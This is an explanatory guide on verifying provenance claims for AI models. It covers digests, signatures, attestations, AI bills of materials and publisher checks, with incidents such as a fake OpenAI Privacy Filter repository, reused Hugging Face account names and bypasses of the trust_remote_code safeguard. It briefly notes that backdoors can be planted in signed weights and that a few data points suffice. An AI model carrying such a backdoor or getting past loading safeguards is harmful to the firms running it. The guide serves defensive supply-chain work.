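# Forged and unverifiable provenance claims for AI models: how they arise and how teams can enforce checks

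## What a provenance claim says and what can prove it

A provenance claim states who published an AI model or dataset, what its makers built it from, and what they did to it. These claims matter because firms increasingly build on models that other people trained. They download a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine its behaviour), train them further, convert them and put the result into a product. Each file or set of files that passes between teams along the way is an artifact, whether it holds weights, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model), a dataset, a converted model or a container image (a program bundled with the software it needs to run). A firm that is wrong about an artifact's origin can end up running a sabotaged model or using data it has no right to use.

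A typical provenance claim is "this is publisher X's model, fine-tuned from Y on dataset Z". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and Y, the starting point, is the base model. On Hugging Face, a public site that hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, most of that claim is a few lines of text. The uploader types `base_model` and `datasets`, each followed by a name, at the top of a file called README.md, and the site displays the names on the model's page, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains. The site also infers whether to label the model a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised version. Nobody has to show that the entries are true. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool for tracing models' ancestry, describes the base-model field as optional and unverified.

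Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's public-log software, requires each part of a claim to have someone who can check it. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* applies this rule to a fictional phone maker's software update. Only the phone maker can tell whether a file was a genuine release, anyone can check that no version number occurs twice, and finding malware takes a security company. The claim about X's model also has parts that different parties can check.

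| Part of the claim | Evidence that bears on it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher: X released this | A signature from X's key or account | Anyone who knows which key or account is really X's |
| Exact bytes: this file is the one X released | A digest that came from X by a trusted route | Anyone who has the file |
| Lineage: the weights descend from Y | A training record that names Y's digest, or a statistical comparison of the two sets of weights | Holders of the record, or anyone with both models |
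| Training data: Z | A training record that names Z's digest | Mostly X; outsiders only if X opens up the data and the run |
| Build process: this code, with these settings, produced the weights | An attestation from the system that ran the training | Anyone with reason to trust that system |

The word "this" in the claim refers to a file's exact bytes, which is easy to overlook. Without a digest, the claim isn't tied to any particular file. Readers also take "on dataset Z" to mean "on Z and nothing else", but a record that Z was used doesn't show that no other data was.

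*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists more training facts worth recording, including code versions, software libraries, random seeds, hardware and checksums of the training logs. The paper criticizes developers for rarely binding such facts cryptographically to the files they describe.

### Digests, signatures, attestations and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length, whether one sentence or 16 GB of model weights, into a short value of fixed length called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. *Hash Functions*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest, or construct a second file to match the digest of a given one. Two files with equal digests are therefore the same file for practical purposes, but only while the hash function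 remains secure. NIST deprecated an older function, SHA-1, in 2011 and barred it from digital signatures at the end of 2013, partly because researchers had found an attack on it.

So a digest can show only that a model matches an expected value. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running language models locally, points out that this comparison is only as secure as the way the user got the expected digest. An attacker who controls a download page can replace both the model and the digest printed beside it.

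A signature closes that gap by tying the digest to a key. The signer combines the digest with a private key to produce a value that anyone can check with the matching public key, but that nobody can produce without the private one. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved the digest, but not who that holder is. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, identifies the holder by account. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a newly made key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, this tells a user that the signer had successfully logged in under that identity at that time. A thief may still have been using the account, the owner may not have been authorized to sign that file, or the file itself may be bad.

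A bare signature is also vague. *Software attestations*, from SLSA, a project that sets supply-chain security levels for software, describes it as a single bit of information whose meaning the signer and verifier must agree on beforehand. One firm may sign a file to show that it built it, another to show that it scanned it for malware. An attestation makes the meaning explicit. The attester signs a subject, which identifies the artifact by its digest, together with a predicate, which contains facts about the artifact. For the model above, the subject would be the digest of X's weights, and the predicate could list the digests of Y and Z, the version of the training code and the run's start and end times.

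An attestation's value depends on who or what recorded the facts. A training system that logs its inputs as it loads them is a more reliable source than an engineer who fills in a form a week later, though the two attestations may look alike. Although Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a vendor of software supply-chain tools, their *Agentic process evidence* (2026) acknowledges that a valid signature shows neither that the signed facts are true nor that they include everything relevant. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, accepts this limit. It attaches "as attested by identity A" to every claim, and its remedy for a false claim is that users trust A less from then on. That helps users judge A's next model, but not the one the false claim described. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* opens by promising "unfalsifiable provenance", but a better guide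 is its later warning that attestations do not guarantee a secure artifact and bring no benefit until someone verifies them.

A stolen key can undermine all of this unnoticed, because a thief's signature passes the same check as the owner's. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* points out that a thief with the phone maker's key could send a malicious update to one targeted customer without anyone else seeing it. A transparency log is a public record that people can add to, but they can't remove or alter entries without being noticed. If users refuse signatures that are missing from the log, the thief has to record the malicious update's signature there, where others can see it.

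Somebody has to check a transparency log for it to be useful. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to shop cameras that nobody watches, and notes, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Only the owner of an identity can tell whether a Sigstore entry under it is a genuine signature or a misuse, so a publisher that never searches the log for its own name leaves its users with little protection. Logs suit what Trillian calls "trust but verify", in which users act on a claim immediately and rely on verifiers to catch falsehoods later. The alternative is to verify before use, and the documentation recommends doing more of this as the possible loss grows. Models that never leave a firm may have no log entry to check, because attestations that GitHub generates for private repositories do not go into a transparency log.

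None of this evidence shows that a model is safe. A publisher can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off), then hash and sign the weights, attest truthfully to their base model and log all of it, and every check will pass. Tan and colleagues therefore treat backdoors as a threat that integrity checks alone cannot rule out, and CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee performance or robustness.

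### Missing, unsupported, mistaken and forged claims

Often there is no claim to check. Horwitz and colleagues, as cited by Bin Adil and Aamir, found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parentage. Some of those presumably have no parent, so the share that omit a parent is smaller. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on the site, found that only 67.04% had a model card, the main form of documentation there. Documentation is also incomplete for popular models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of an AI system's components, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The fields the format requires were always present, but those describing the model itself, such as its limitations, were weak or missing.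 The measure is also generous, because it counts any filled field as complete, even if the content is false.

Neither a blank field nor a claim without evidence is a sign of bad faith. A lone `base_model` line may be accurate even though the person relying on it cannot verify it. Whether a claim can be verified depends on who is checking as well as on the claim itself. X's engineers may have logs that settle the matter, but X's customers cannot see them.

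Honest mistakes are harder to count. Someone might upload the wrong checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), or copy the README from last month's model and forget to change the dataset it lists. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or incorrect. That figure combines missing and incorrect fields, so it doesn't show how often fields are incorrect. Signing doesn't prevent these mistakes, because the signature is valid even if the engineer signs an incorrect record.

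A forged claim is deliberately false and made to look supported. The forger might open an account whose name resembles a known publisher's, or sign with someone else's identity.

Technical checks can find a blank, a lack of evidence or a contradiction, but they cannot tell a mistake from a forgery, because the difference depends on what somebody knew. Bin Adil and Aamir recount three disputes that show how much the evidence can prove. In June 2024 the Llama3-V project turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. That September, outsiders compared weights and found that the claims made for Reflection-70B, a much-advertised fine-tune, did not hold up, but the comparison could not show whether its makers had lied or made a mistake. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a statistical profile of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and that of Alibaba's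 Qwen2.5-14B, whereas unrelated models score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis. A team facing a case like Pangu's should record that it has strong grounds for suspicion but no proof of forgery.

### Why models are harder to check than software

A reviewer can, with effort, read source code and see what it does, but can't do the same with a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. A small amount of bad data can also do lasting damage to the weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a few data points are enough to add a backdoor.

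A second way to check where software came from is to rebuild the software. For example, transparency.dev describes how anyone can fetch the logged version of the firmware code for a small device called the USBArmory, run the logged tools and check that the result has the logged digest. Model training rarely allows this, mainly because computers round after nearly every operation on fractional numbers, so the order of a sum affects its result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware. The differences are tiny at first, but two training runs with the same configuration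 can produce meaningfully different models, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

Some engineers think people exaggerate the problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the US Software Engineering Institute's view that careful control of random seeds and parallelism makes it ordinary engineering, and describes a method that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. It also reports the usual limit, that a run may repeat on one platform and software release but differ on another processor or framework version. Donaghy and colleagues call repeating a run on the same platform and release "determinism" and reserve "reproducibility" for identical bits across different hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training stack of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to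 end. That lets DeepSeek repeat its own work, but an outsider would still need the data and the code, and perhaps the same machines.

Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn, is an exception. Gensyn fixed the order of every sum and every batch of data, so an auditor with one ordinary computer can replay any training step and compare the result bit for bit. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so Gensyn relies on many auditors who each certify some of the steps. Training ran about five times slower than an optimised version in PyTorch, the standard framework, and hashing the model's state at every step, as the released run did, cut the speed by a further fifth. Few publishers will accept that slowdown. For nearly all models in use, nobody can repeat the run and compare digests, so training claims rest on records and witnesses.

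People also change models after release by fine-tuning them, merging several into one or converting them to smaller formats. Each change produces a new digest that the publisher's signature does not cover, so CoSAI asks whoever makes the change to sign the new artifact. If they don't, a user may be running a file that carries the original publisher's name but that the publisher has never seen.

### One model, four hand-overs

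Suppose a firm takes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, with 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model takes up 16 GB. The firm fine-tunes it on a dataset it has bought, then quantises it, storing each weight in fewer bits so the model needs less memory. At 4 bits per weight, the file shrinks to about 4 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors the format needs. The firm then serves the model to customers.

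Four teams share the work. At intake, the platform team downloads the model and the data team receives the dataset. At the fine-tuning hand-over, both go to the training team, which produces a new 16 GB model. The training team passes that model to the platform team, which converts it to a 4 GB file, and the product team receives and deploys the file. Each hand-over can have a promotion gate, a control point that checks an artifact's claims and then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact.

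By the end, the firm has three sets of weights with three different digests, and the outside publisher could have signed only the original download. The product team wants to tell customers that the service runs on this publisher's model, fine-tuned on licensed data. To support that claim, it needs records linking the 4 GB file to the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model to the download and the dataset. It also needs some reason to believe what the publisher and the data seller said about their own products. If the training team did not record which download it started from, the product team has only the 4 GB file and its name as evidence.

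## List the claims and find the missing evidence

The product team's statement to customers contains at least five claims: that the publisher released the download, that the training team started from that download, that it trained only on the purchased dataset, that the seller had the right to sell that dataset, and that the 4 GB file came from the resulting model. Any one of these could be false while the others are true, so the firm has to check them separately. The simplest way to keep track is a claim register, a table with one row per claim.

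Each row of the register lists the claim, who makes it, what evidence the firm holds, the digest of the file it concerns and who checks it. The claimant is whoever first made the statement, so if the platform team copies the publisher's description into an internal catalogue, the publisher is still the claimant and the firm has no more evidence than before. Somebody other than the claimant should check the claim. The claim also has to be specific enough that it could be proved false, such as "trained on version 3 of dataset Z" rather than "trained on high-quality data".

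### Training claims and release claims

Tan and colleagues list claims that a team can start with. Training claims describe how an artifact was made, and release claims describe what it is and how others can use it safely.

| Type | Claim | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data | Dataset names, versions or digests, and how the run sampled from them |
| Training | Code | Training scripts, configuration and the saved version of each |
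| Training | Environment | Exact list of software packages, digest of the container image, versions of critical libraries |
| Training | Settings | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, as hashes |
| Training | Compute | Type of processor, driver and toolchain versions, as hashes |
| Training | Run records | Start and end times, checksum of the logs, digests of the output files |
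| Release | Identity | Name, version and digest, and optionally who signed |
| Release | File format | A safe format for weights, not one such as pickle, which can run code when someone opens the file |
| Release | Embedded code | Whether the artifact includes custom code, converters or loaders |
| Release | Scans | Results of malware, file and package scans, with the tools' versions |
| Release | Evaluations | Results of basic tests, and their hashes |
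| Release | Permissions | The network, file and graphics-processor access that the model needs |

A firm can check many of an outside model's release claims itself because it has the file. It can compute the digest, see the format, look for embedded code and rerun the scans. Training claims are harder to check because the weights contain no list of the data or settings used to train the model, and most of the gaps in a register are in these claims.

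A publisher can hash an entry, such as its batch size, to commit to the value without revealing it, but users can check the value only if the publisher discloses it later. Surprisingly, the list has no entry for the base model, even though fine-tuning starts from one. It also has no entry for the right to use the training data. A firm should add both.

### A first register for the 8-billion-parameter model

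Suppose the firm creates its register only after all four hand-overs, when the product team asks for it. In the table below, A is the digest of the original download, B of the dataset, C of the fine-tuned model and D of the 4 GB file.

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence the firm holds | Digest | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher released this download | The account that uploaded it | The account's name | A | Platform team |
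| The download's format cannot run code on loading | The same account | The file itself | A | Platform team |
| The publisher trained the model on public web text | The publisher, on the model card | None | None | Nobody in the firm can |
| The seller may license the dataset for training | The data seller | A contract that gives the dataset's name | None | Data team |
| Fine-tuning started from the download | Training team | A configuration file that gives the model's name | C, but not A | Platform team |
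| Fine-tuning used the purchased dataset and nothing else | Training team | A log of every data file the run loaded | B and C | Data team |
| The fine-tuned model passed its evaluation | Training team | A slide with the scores | None | Product team |
| The 4 GB file is a conversion of the fine-tuned model | Platform team | The conversion command, with a file name | D, but not C | Training team |
| The service runs on the publisher's model, fine-tuned on licensed data | Product team | Only the rows above | D | Whoever approves statements to customers |

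The customer statement in the last row has no evidence of its own, so it is only as reliable as the rows it depends on. Several of those rows have a name where a digest should be. The configuration file names the model the training team started from, but the publisher may have replaced the files under that name after the platform team's download. If the training machine still has its copy, the platform team can hash it and compare the result with A in a few minutes. Otherwise, the firm has to compare the weights, which gives weaker evidence.

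The evaluation row is easier to fix. The scores on the slide may be from an earlier checkpoint, but the product team can rerun the tests, preferably on the 4 GB file that customers will use.

Nobody in the firm can fill in the row about the publisher's own training data, but the firm can find out why it is empty. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, asks anyone who lists a program's components to state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. The same distinction is useful here because a publisher that withholds its list of datasets might show it under a confidentiality agreement, whereas one that never kept a list can't. The register should also allow "we haven't asked", which will probably be the most common answer in a first draft.

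### How much publishers leave out

A firm that builds on public models should expect many gaps in their provenance metadata. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models on 8 August 2025 for their licence audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. Only 568,496 models (29.6%) named a base model, and 136,890 (7.1%) named any training datasets.

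Uploaders can leave either field blank or fill it in wrongly. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorDex* that users frequently copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the record of a model's true lineage. Jewitt and colleagues looked up 12,514 distinct dataset names from model cards and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site. The rest may be private, deleted or misspelled, but a user who has only the name can't tell which.

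Later counts seem to disagree with these figures, mostly because they cover different sets of models. In March 2026 Lan and colleagues found base-model information for 25.8% of 2,751,212 repositories. If both studies counted the same field, the share fell from 29.6% in August because the site grew by nearly 830,000 repositories, while only about 140,000 more models named a base. The information was missing from 54.3% of the top fifth of models by downloads, compared with more than 88% of rarely downloaded models.

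Few of the blanks are likely to belong to models without a parent, since Lan and colleagues estimate that fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of all models on the site by 2025. That estimate must be rough, because so many models lack the metadata needed to classify them.

Estimates vary more for datasets. Erfan and colleagues looked only at models with more than 100 downloads and found that 39.35% of them named a dataset, more than five times the rate across the whole site. Only 38,542 models are in that group, so most of the models that name a dataset have 100 or fewer downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted downloads instead of models, and used hired annotators to look up data sources that the metadata often misses. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The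 similarity to 39.35% is a coincidence, since one study measured filled fields and the other measured downloads. For a firm choosing a widely used model, the download figure is probably the better guide.

Publishers often omit what they did to the base model, too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counts 167,089 language models, 52.7% of those studied, with no stated method of reuse, and describes software that predicts the missing entries. A firm can use a prediction to decide where to look, but the register should list the software, not the publisher, as the claimant.

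### What an AI bill of materials records

Publishers can also record claims like these in an AI bill of materials. CISA names two formats widely used for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, and both now cover AI. CycloneDX treats a model as a component, as it does a software library. The model's entry gives its name, version, identifier and licence, and has further fields for datasets, training settings, limitations, and links to code and papers. SPDX standardises how developers report the licences and origins of software, and its newer AI and dataset profiles add models, datasets and the relationships between them. Tan and colleagues put their release claims in a CycloneDX file and bundle it with the scan reports and signatures that serve as evidence.

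An ordinary software bill of materials can leave out most of a model's provenance. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. A fully fine-tuned model runs without its base model's file or its training data, so a bill that follows this definition could omit both. It could also omit the weights, because CISA allows authors to exclude files that aren't code. CISA accepts that AI systems may need more, and refers readers to guidance it wrote with its G7 partners.

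The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published that guidance in May 2026. It lists 50 minimum elements for AI bills in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself, including its author, signature, date and tool, and the stage at which the author generated it |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components, producer, data flows, use of data and intended application |
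| Models | 13 | Each model's name, producer, version, digest, licence and training methods, and a description that includes its lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's name, digest, origin, contents, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
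| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating measures such as uptime |

The elements are voluntary, but in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects them to influence contracts and procurement. It also notes that they overlap with the technical documentation the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

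The metadata cluster helps someone filling in a register because it separates the bill's author from the model's producer, which shows who is making the claim. It also records when the author generated the bill, which matters because a tool run only on the finished weights can't have recorded the training as it happened. The G7 group's definition of a dependency suits models better than CISA's because it includes components that are "largely derived" from others, so a base model can be listed as a dependency.

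The elements are also loose in other ways. Lineage has no element of its own and falls under the model description, along with capabilities and limitations. The model digest may cover the weights or another related file. A bill of materials can satisfy the training element by linking to a model card, which is the same self-reported text that the firm was trying to check.

### Why a complete bill can still be false

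Suppose the training team reuses last month's README, which names an older version of the publisher's model. A bill-of-materials generator copies the base model's name from the README into a CycloneDX file and adds the correct digest of the new weights, and the team signs the file. The bill is complete, correctly formatted and validly signed, but it names the wrong base model because nobody compared the README with the training run.

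CISA says an author's signature on a bill of materials covers only the bill's source and integrity. CISA's minimum elements don't cover accuracy or completeness. To check those, it suggests tools that analyse a program and find components the bill doesn't list. Nobody can extract a list of datasets from a model's weights in the same way.

Completeness scores don't solve the problem either. Erfan and colleagues used a generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, which scores each bill out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and gives each category

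*score = weight × (fields present ÷ total fields)*.

The generator scores each bill of materials out of 100, with 20 points for required fields, 20 for metadata, 20 for basic facts about the model, 30 for the model card and 10 for external links. It then applies penalties for missing important fields. An invented dataset name would score as much as a real one. The mean score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

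The generator may have caused some of the blanks. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and training information, were empty in every bill, yet it is unlikely that none of the publishers had described intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear. A firm that finds a blank in a generated bill should therefore check the model card before asking the publisher.

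Studies of whether generated bills are accurate are much smaller. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write some fields, and grades the tool's output for eight open-source projects. It rates 59% of 124 fields perfect and 32% good (minor omissions). About 11 fields had large gaps or factual errors, and the language model sometimes made things up. The developers graded their own tool, on projects whose code and documentation were open to it.

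Generated bills of materials can be incomplete even for ordinary software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a test of seven tools on 50 Rust projects, in which the bills consistently listed fewer components than the projects contained. The testers could compare the bills with reliable records of each project's components, but such records rarely exist for a public model's training data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) reports missing hashes, invalid timestamps and wrongly labelled components. Software can catch errors like these by checking a bill against the format's rules, but a false dataset name in the right format would pass. CISA thinks recipients of software bills can now expect accurate data, but there is little evidence yet to support the same expectation for AI.

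Automation also leaves a lot for people to do. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a large multinational software company, where researchers used outside data services and web scraping to fill 40% of the fields for third-party models. Somebody would have to ask the publishers about the rest, and the filled fields presumably repeat what publishers had posted online. A firm can still save time by importing a bill of materials into its register, with one row per statement and the statement's source as the claimant, as long as it leaves the evidence column empty until somebody finds evidence.

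## Check who published an outside model

In the firm's first register, the only evidence that the publisher released the download was the name of the account that uploaded it. That is weak evidence because anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a model under a famous name. The platform team can get better evidence by following five steps at intake, before other teams build on the model.

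| Step | What to record | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the publisher's own announcement | The page's address and the date of the check | No page on a site that the publisher is known to run |
| 2. Match the account | The account name in the publisher's link | Any difference in spelling, or a redirect to another account |
| 3. Fix the exact revision | The version identifier and the SHA-256 digest of every file | The files differ from the ones the team examined |
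| 4. Refuse bundled code | Whether the download includes code, and who reviewed it | The model won't load without unreviewed code |
| 5. Copy the files to an internal store | The location, and the digests after copying | The digests don't match those from step 3 |

The order matters because the last three steps preserve whatever file the team chose in the first two. A team that picks an impostor's file and records its digest will keep approving that file.

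KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German security guide, advises first following the link from the maker's official website or documentation instead of searching for the model by name. If the maker offers the model in the format the firm needs, the team should use that version. If someone else converted and published the version, the team should find out who they are, how long their account has been active and how they made the file. If there is no announcement from the supposed publisher, the register should name the account as the claimant and mark the publisher as unverified, and the gate can quarantine the model until the supposed publisher replies.

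Hugging Face helps somewhat with the second step by letting an organisation prove that it controls a particular web domain. This verification helps only a user who already knows which domain belongs to the publisher. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) put adoption at only 3.19%, so at that time a lack of verification was no reason for suspicion.

The third step relies on how Hugging Face stores models. Each model is a Git repository, a folder in which every saved version, or commit, has an identifier computed from its contents. Loading software fetches the latest version unless the user supplies a commit identifier in the `revision` setting. Entering a branch name such as `main` does not fix the version, because the name moves to each new commit. Git usually computes its identifiers with SHA-1, which NIST has barred from signatures, so there is good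 reason to record SHA-256 digests as well.

### A fake OpenAI release

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its real address is `openai/privacy-filter`, where the first part is the account and the second is the model (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's own PDF. The one notable difference was an instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

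The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks someone almost certainly inflated both figures. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Downloads averaged more than 13,500 an hour, but there is no list of downloaders' names to check.

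Downloads and likes are therefore poor evidence of who published a model. An attacker can inflate both by using many accounts and machines. Even genuine popularity shows only that many people chose the same repository, perhaps because it was already popular.

The link to OpenAI's PDF was no better as evidence, since anyone can link to OpenAI. An impostor can't easily get OpenAI's website to link to the impostor's account. A team that started at OpenAI's announcement would have arrived at `openai` instead of the fake.

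HiddenLayer calls the fake typosquatting, registering a name that people will mistake for a better-known one. *TypoSmart* (2025), which presents a detector for such names, attributes the problem to registries' permissive naming rules and gives the example `qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased`, with a q in place of each g. Software can catch a swap like that by comparing spellings. The fake Privacy Filter would be harder to catch because its model name was identical to the real one and `Open-OSS` isn't a misspelling of `openai`.

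Spelling checks also work less well on models than on ordinary software. A small change to a software package's name is a warning sign, but *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) points out that model names contain version numbers, sizes and abbreviations, and argues that conventional detectors will therefore miss some attacks. "Qwen2" and "Qwen3", for example, differ by one character, and both are real Alibaba model families. Comparing the account with the publisher's link avoids this problem because the team only has to check for an exact match.

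HiddenLayer also found six repositories under a different account, all uploaded on 24 April, with nearly the same malicious script. One was called `DeepSeek-V4-Pro`, so a user searching for DeepSeek's model by name could have found it.

### Names that change owners

A correct match can later become wrong. If a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how this affects software that fetches models by name alone. Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

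They describe two versions of the problem, using an invented company called DentalAI. In the first, DentalAI deletes its account and its model disappears. Software that requests the model gets an error until a stranger registers "DentalAI" and uploads a model with the old name. The software then works again, but it loads the stranger's model. In the second, another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so nothing breaks. When a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's model. SC Media notes that this version is less likely to arouse suspicion because users never see an outage.

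Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both listed Hugging Face models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each catalogue, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded their own model and deployed it through the catalogue. Both times they gained access to the environment that ran the model, and they removed their code afterwards. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, also offered several models with names that anyone could claim.

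Vertex AI put a green tick beside the models it offered from Hugging Face. The tick meant Google had verified that the model could run on its service, but a customer could easily have thought it meant Google had checked the publisher.

Google received the report in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose author has gone. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. SecurityWeek reports that Saraf and Balassiano also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but the two researchers describe no vendor changes other than Google's scans. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained for any organisation that fetches models by name alone.

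If the firm's software requests a fixed revision, this attack produces an error instead of delivering the stranger's model, because the stranger's repository doesn't contain the commit that the firm approved. An internal copy is better still, since the software keeps working after the publisher has left.

Neither measure helps with references that the platform team doesn't know about. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under account names that someone else could re-register. Some of these references were in places that reviewers rarely check, such as default settings and example notebooks. The team should search the firm's code for model names and confirm that each account still exists. If a name redirects to a different account, the team should treat that account as a new publisher and repeat the first two steps, even though the transfer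 may be legitimate.

### Fake Qwen2 models and bundled code

Some models come with Python files that must be run to load them. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which loads models, is meant to run these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call the practice a critical security concern. Turning on the setting gives the uploader the same access to the machine as the person loading the model, so it is important to know who the uploader is.

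In October 2026, Pluto Security reported a campaign that exploited this setting. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, which posed as small test versions of Qwen2. The bundled code ran before any weights loaded. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no real model, only a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

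That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of just over 32,000 for the campaign. Pluto warns that the download count isn't the number of infected servers. Automated systems probably account for many of the downloads, since so many people seem unlikely to have wanted a model that didn't exist.

Scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, had checked the files on Hugging Face and reported no threat. They searched for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python code did. A better scanner might have caught this script, but no malware scanner can establish who published a model. If a stranger uploads an exact copy of a publisher's harmless model, the scan will be clean even though the publisher claim is false.

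The campaign continued after Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, deleted the linked accounts in response to complaints. Within days, 19 new repositories appeared, and when Pluto published its findings, a copy of the main fake was still available from another account. A firm that allows only digests it has approved would have blocked all of these without knowing about the campaign, while a firm that only blocks names it knows are malicious would have needed a new entry for each.

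### When the safeguard fails

Keeping `trust_remote_code` off is the right default, but in 2026 researchers disclosed several ways to bypass the setting. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that one flaw let a malicious configuration file run code during a routine load, even with the setting off. Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, lists the affected Transformers versions as 4.56.0 through 5.2.x.

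*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes similar flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library used mainly for image generators. The library checked for bundled code at one point and loaded the code at another, so a repository could pass the check and still run code. In one case, the attacker had about 0.3 seconds between two requests to change the files. Loading a fixed revision would prevent this kind of switch, but another variant worked even when the user loaded the model from a local copy. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May.

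The platform team therefore needs up-to-date libraries as well as the right setting. It should also load each new model for the first time on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and can't reach the internet. If the firm needs a model that won't load without running its own code, somebody should read the code at the fixed revision and record the review in the register. Approval covers only that revision, so any later change to the code needs another review.

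### How common malicious repositories are

Malicious models appear to be rare on Hugging Face, despite these cases. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 as part of a project called Malspark. The scan found five malicious ones, or about one in 655,000, with 2,428 downloads between them. The word "victims" in the title is misleading because, as Düzgün acknowledges, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

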